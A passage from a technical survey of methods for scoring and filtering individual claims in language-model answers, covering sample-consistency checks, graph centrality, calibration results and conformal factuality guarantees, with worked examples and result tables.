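$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

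Another version simply asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues tested both versions on 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, 73% of which contained an error. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong sentences, on which random guessing would score 0.73. Average token probability scored 0.83, and the entailment and question versions each scored 0.93. More samples brought diminishing gains. The correlation between the question version's passage scores and human ratings was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty.

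A sentence can be partly true and partly false, so later methods apply the same idea to single claims. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) represents each fact as a triple, such as (Ada Lovelace, born in, London).

The share of samples that support a claim ignores which samples they are. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, draw a graph with one node for each sampled answer and one for each distinct claim in them, and link an answer to every claim it entails. The number of links at a claim is its ordinary support. Their best score is closeness centrality, which also depends on how near the claim is to everything else. In a connected graph with $|V|$ nodes, where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $v$ and $u$, it is

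$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

Suppose that three answers contain these claims:

| Claim | Answers that contain it | Support | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| D | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

C and D each appear in only one answer, but C's answer also contains two claims that other answers repeat, while D's contains one. Closeness therefore ranks C higher. The score needs a correction curve before anyone reads it as a confidence, because it is not a probability. Even a claim that appears in every answer scores only 0.67 here.

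Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with asking the model directly how confident it is in the claim or whether the claim is true. The table gives the AUROC with ten sampled answers. The PopQA prompts are requests for a paragraph of facts about a subject.

| Model and test | Stated confidence | "True" probability | Support | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, FActScore | 0.748 | 0.609 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
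| GPT-4, FActScore | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Llama-3-70B, FActScore | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.829 | 0.867 |
| GPT-3.5, PopQA | 0.623 | 0.614 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3-70B, PopQA | 0.663 | 0.572 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness is best in every row, but most of its advantage over asking the model directly comes from resampling, which ordinary support also uses. How the user asks also matters, since the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57 when the model stated its confidence while splitting the text into claims.

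Recent work mostly refines these families of scores. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) adds two more centrality measures to the graph method. It also extends an approach that turns each claim into a question and measures how much the model's answers vary. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) proposes another fast way to score claims.

### How well calibrated the scores are

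*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured the calibration of claim scores for seven instruct models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The next table averages the results for the smallest model in each family on two of the three test sets, biographies and LongFact, which has questions on 38 topics.

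| Score | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.115 | 0.829 | 0.077 | 0.798 |
| The same, ignoring samples that do not mention it | 0.404 | 0.649 | 0.125 | 0.610 |
| Probability of "True", claim alone | 0.307 | 0.751 | 0.169 | 0.704 |
| Probability of "True", with context | 0.289 | 0.758 | 0.138 | 0.759 |
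| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.376 | 0.668 | 0.057 | 0.658 |

Plain support is the most dependable score, with the best AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of these models and test sets. Ignoring samples that don't mention a claim makes the score unreliable, even though an answer can leave out a fact without contradicting it. If one sample repeats an invented detail and nine never mention it, plain support is 10%, but ignoring those nine raises the score to 100%.

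The stated rating has the lowest average error on LongFact and one of the highest on biographies, yet its AUROC is about 0.66 on both. The other results suggest that most claims on LongFact were true and many in the biographies were false, in which case a model that gives nearly every claim a high rating would produce this pattern. Larger models gave better ratings. On biographies, the rating's ECE fell from 0.268 with Llama 3 8B to 0.106 with Llama 3 70B, while the error of plain support stayed at 0.100.

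Support and ratings make different mistakes, so the paper also combines them. One of its formulas starts from a weighted average of two confidences $A$ and $B$ and shifts the weight according to their difference. Written out, the result is

$$c = \alpha A + (1-\alpha) B - \gamma (B - A)^2$$

The last term lowers the confidence whenever the two scores disagree. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, scores of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.50 instead of 0.55. For Llama-3-8B on biographies, the ECE was 0.041 with this term, compared with 0.100 for support alone and 0.109 for a weighted average. The settings were chosen on a labelled validation set, so part of the gain comes from fitting to labels. To compare the scores themselves, the paper fitted no temperature or correction curve, so it does not show how well those repairs work on claims.

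Confidence looked better calibrated for whole answers than for their individual claims, but averaging can hide errors. If an answer has three true claims at 50% confidence and two false ones at 75%, its average confidence is 60%, which matches the share of true claims, yet the ECE over the claims is 0.60. Scoring claims still helps when a user wants one number for the whole answer. For Llama-3-8B's biographies, the average support of the claims had an ECE of 0.056 against the share of true claims, while asking the model about the whole answer gave 0.451.

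These measurements, like those of SelfCheckGPT and the graph method, come from models released in 2024 or earlier. None of the experiments compares a base model with its tuned version at the level of claims, so they do not show how much of the error is due to preference tuning.

### Removing claims until the rest is probably right

Some users need a text without errors more than a confidence for each statement. Calibrated claims do not guarantee one. If 20 claims each have a 95% chance of being true, and their errors are independent, all 20 are true only 36% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain claims until everything that remains is true with a chosen probability $1 - \alpha$. Their algorithm sets the cut-off as follows:

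1. Collect $n$ calibration answers, split them into claims, and score and check every claim.
2. For each answer $i$, find the safe threshold $r_i$, the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort the safe thresholds and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom as the cut-off $\hat{\tau}$.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above $\hat{\tau}$, and have a language model join them into a text.

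With nine calibration answers, the safe thresholds might be 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. For a target of 80%, the cut-off is the threshold in position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, which is 0.80. In the Lovelace example, applying this cut-off to the corrected confidences keeps the claims about her birthplace and her father. It removes both errors, but also her correct year of birth.

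The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration answers and the new one is equally likely. The new answer's safe threshold is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the ten thresholds. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case a cut-off of 0.80 removes every false claim. If users start asking about more obscure people, or the developer updates the model, false claims may score higher than they did in the calibration answers, and the argument fails.

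A high target also requires enough calibration answers, at least 19 for a 95% target. Nine answers would give position 10, which does not exist, so the only safe choice would be to remove everything.

The guarantee does not require calibrated scores. Applying the same increasing function to every score moves the cut-off along with them, so the same claims survive. The ranking matters instead, because the more false claims score above true ones, the more true claims the method has to remove.

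Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-checked answers from each of three datasets. They scored claims mainly by their support in five further samples. Fewer than a third of the original biographies had no errors, and raising that share to about 80% meant removing about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, raising the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points meant removing a quarter of the claims. On the MATH problems, a similar gain meant removing a tenth.

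The stated probability is an average over prompts and possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose half of their answers for calibration, the share of correct outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An answer with every claim removed also counts as correct.

### Guarantees for groups and for each question

A method that is 90% reliable on average can be much less reliable on some topics. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tested Mohri and Hashimoto's method on more than 8,000 short biographies by GPT-3.5. It was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages were rarely viewed.

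Their remedy lets the cut-off depend on features $X$ of the prompt and answer. They choose a function $g$ that minimises the total loss over the safe thresholds, where an answer with $r = r_i - g(X_i)$ contributes

$$\ell_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\, r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ -\alpha\, r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is nine times as large for a cut-off that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the cut-off up to the level that is safe for 90% of answers. If the features indicate which of several separate groups a prompt belongs to, each group in effect gets its own 90% level. The full procedure also includes the new answer in the fit, which makes the guarantee hold within every chosen group. On the biographies, it kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

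Cherian and colleagues also remove less text by learning a better score. They combine four existing scores, including support in other samples and the model's rating of its own claims, and choose the weights that keep the most claims. On medical questions with a 90% target, the combined score kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for support alone.

Another option is to lower the target probability that an answer contains no false claims, separately for each question, so that about 70% of the claims survive filtering. With a target of 90%, the filter removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, but at 63% it removed almost nothing. The user sees the longer answer along with the probability that it contains no false claims. On the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered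 answers were free of errors.

In this test, "false" means only that GPT-3.5 judged a claim unsupported by a reference answer, and language models had written many of those answers. The scores tracked the truth less well on the biographies, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per text in their main tests to keep the guarantee useful.

### Errors in the claims and their labels

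All these results depend on how answers are split into claims and how those claims are checked. Fadeeva and colleagues dropped about 5% of the claims that GPT-4 extracted from Vicuna's answers because they could not be matched to the original text, partly because GPT-4 had used words that were not in it. When people checked 100 claims, FActScore's automatic labels proved right 77% of the time. If such errors were equally common for true and false claims, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% would look overconfident by 21 points. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many mistakes in earlier labels by crowd workers that they labelled their data themselves.

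The correctness of claims in the same answer is also correlated. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims will be wrong. Suppose each of 100 answers has 20 claims, and the correctness of any two claims in an answer has a correlation of 0.2. The 2,000 claims then estimate accuracy only about as precisely as 420 independent claims would (2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)). Anyone splitting claims into fitting and test sets should therefore keep each answer's claims together. Conformal methods largely avoid the problem because they count each answer once.

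Logical dependence is harder to handle. A proof step may be true given the step before it, but useless once a filter removes that earlier step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that Mohri and Hashimoto's method judges each claim independently, and proposes a coherence standard for reasoning instead. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims make sense on their own.

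Scoring the claims in an answer cannot reveal what the answer leaves out. *FActScore* measures precision, not recall, so a biography that consists of one true sentence gets a perfect score. A medical answer can give the right dose, with justified confidence in every claim, and omit a dangerous interaction with another drug. Filtering out low-scoring claims can create such gaps by removing a true warning. Jiang and colleagues recover some missing facts by collecting claims from several sampled answers and writing a new text from the most certain ones. With GPT-3.5, at 95% precision, the new texts contained 70% more true claims than those from the best rival method. Their method can add only facts that appear in at least one sample.
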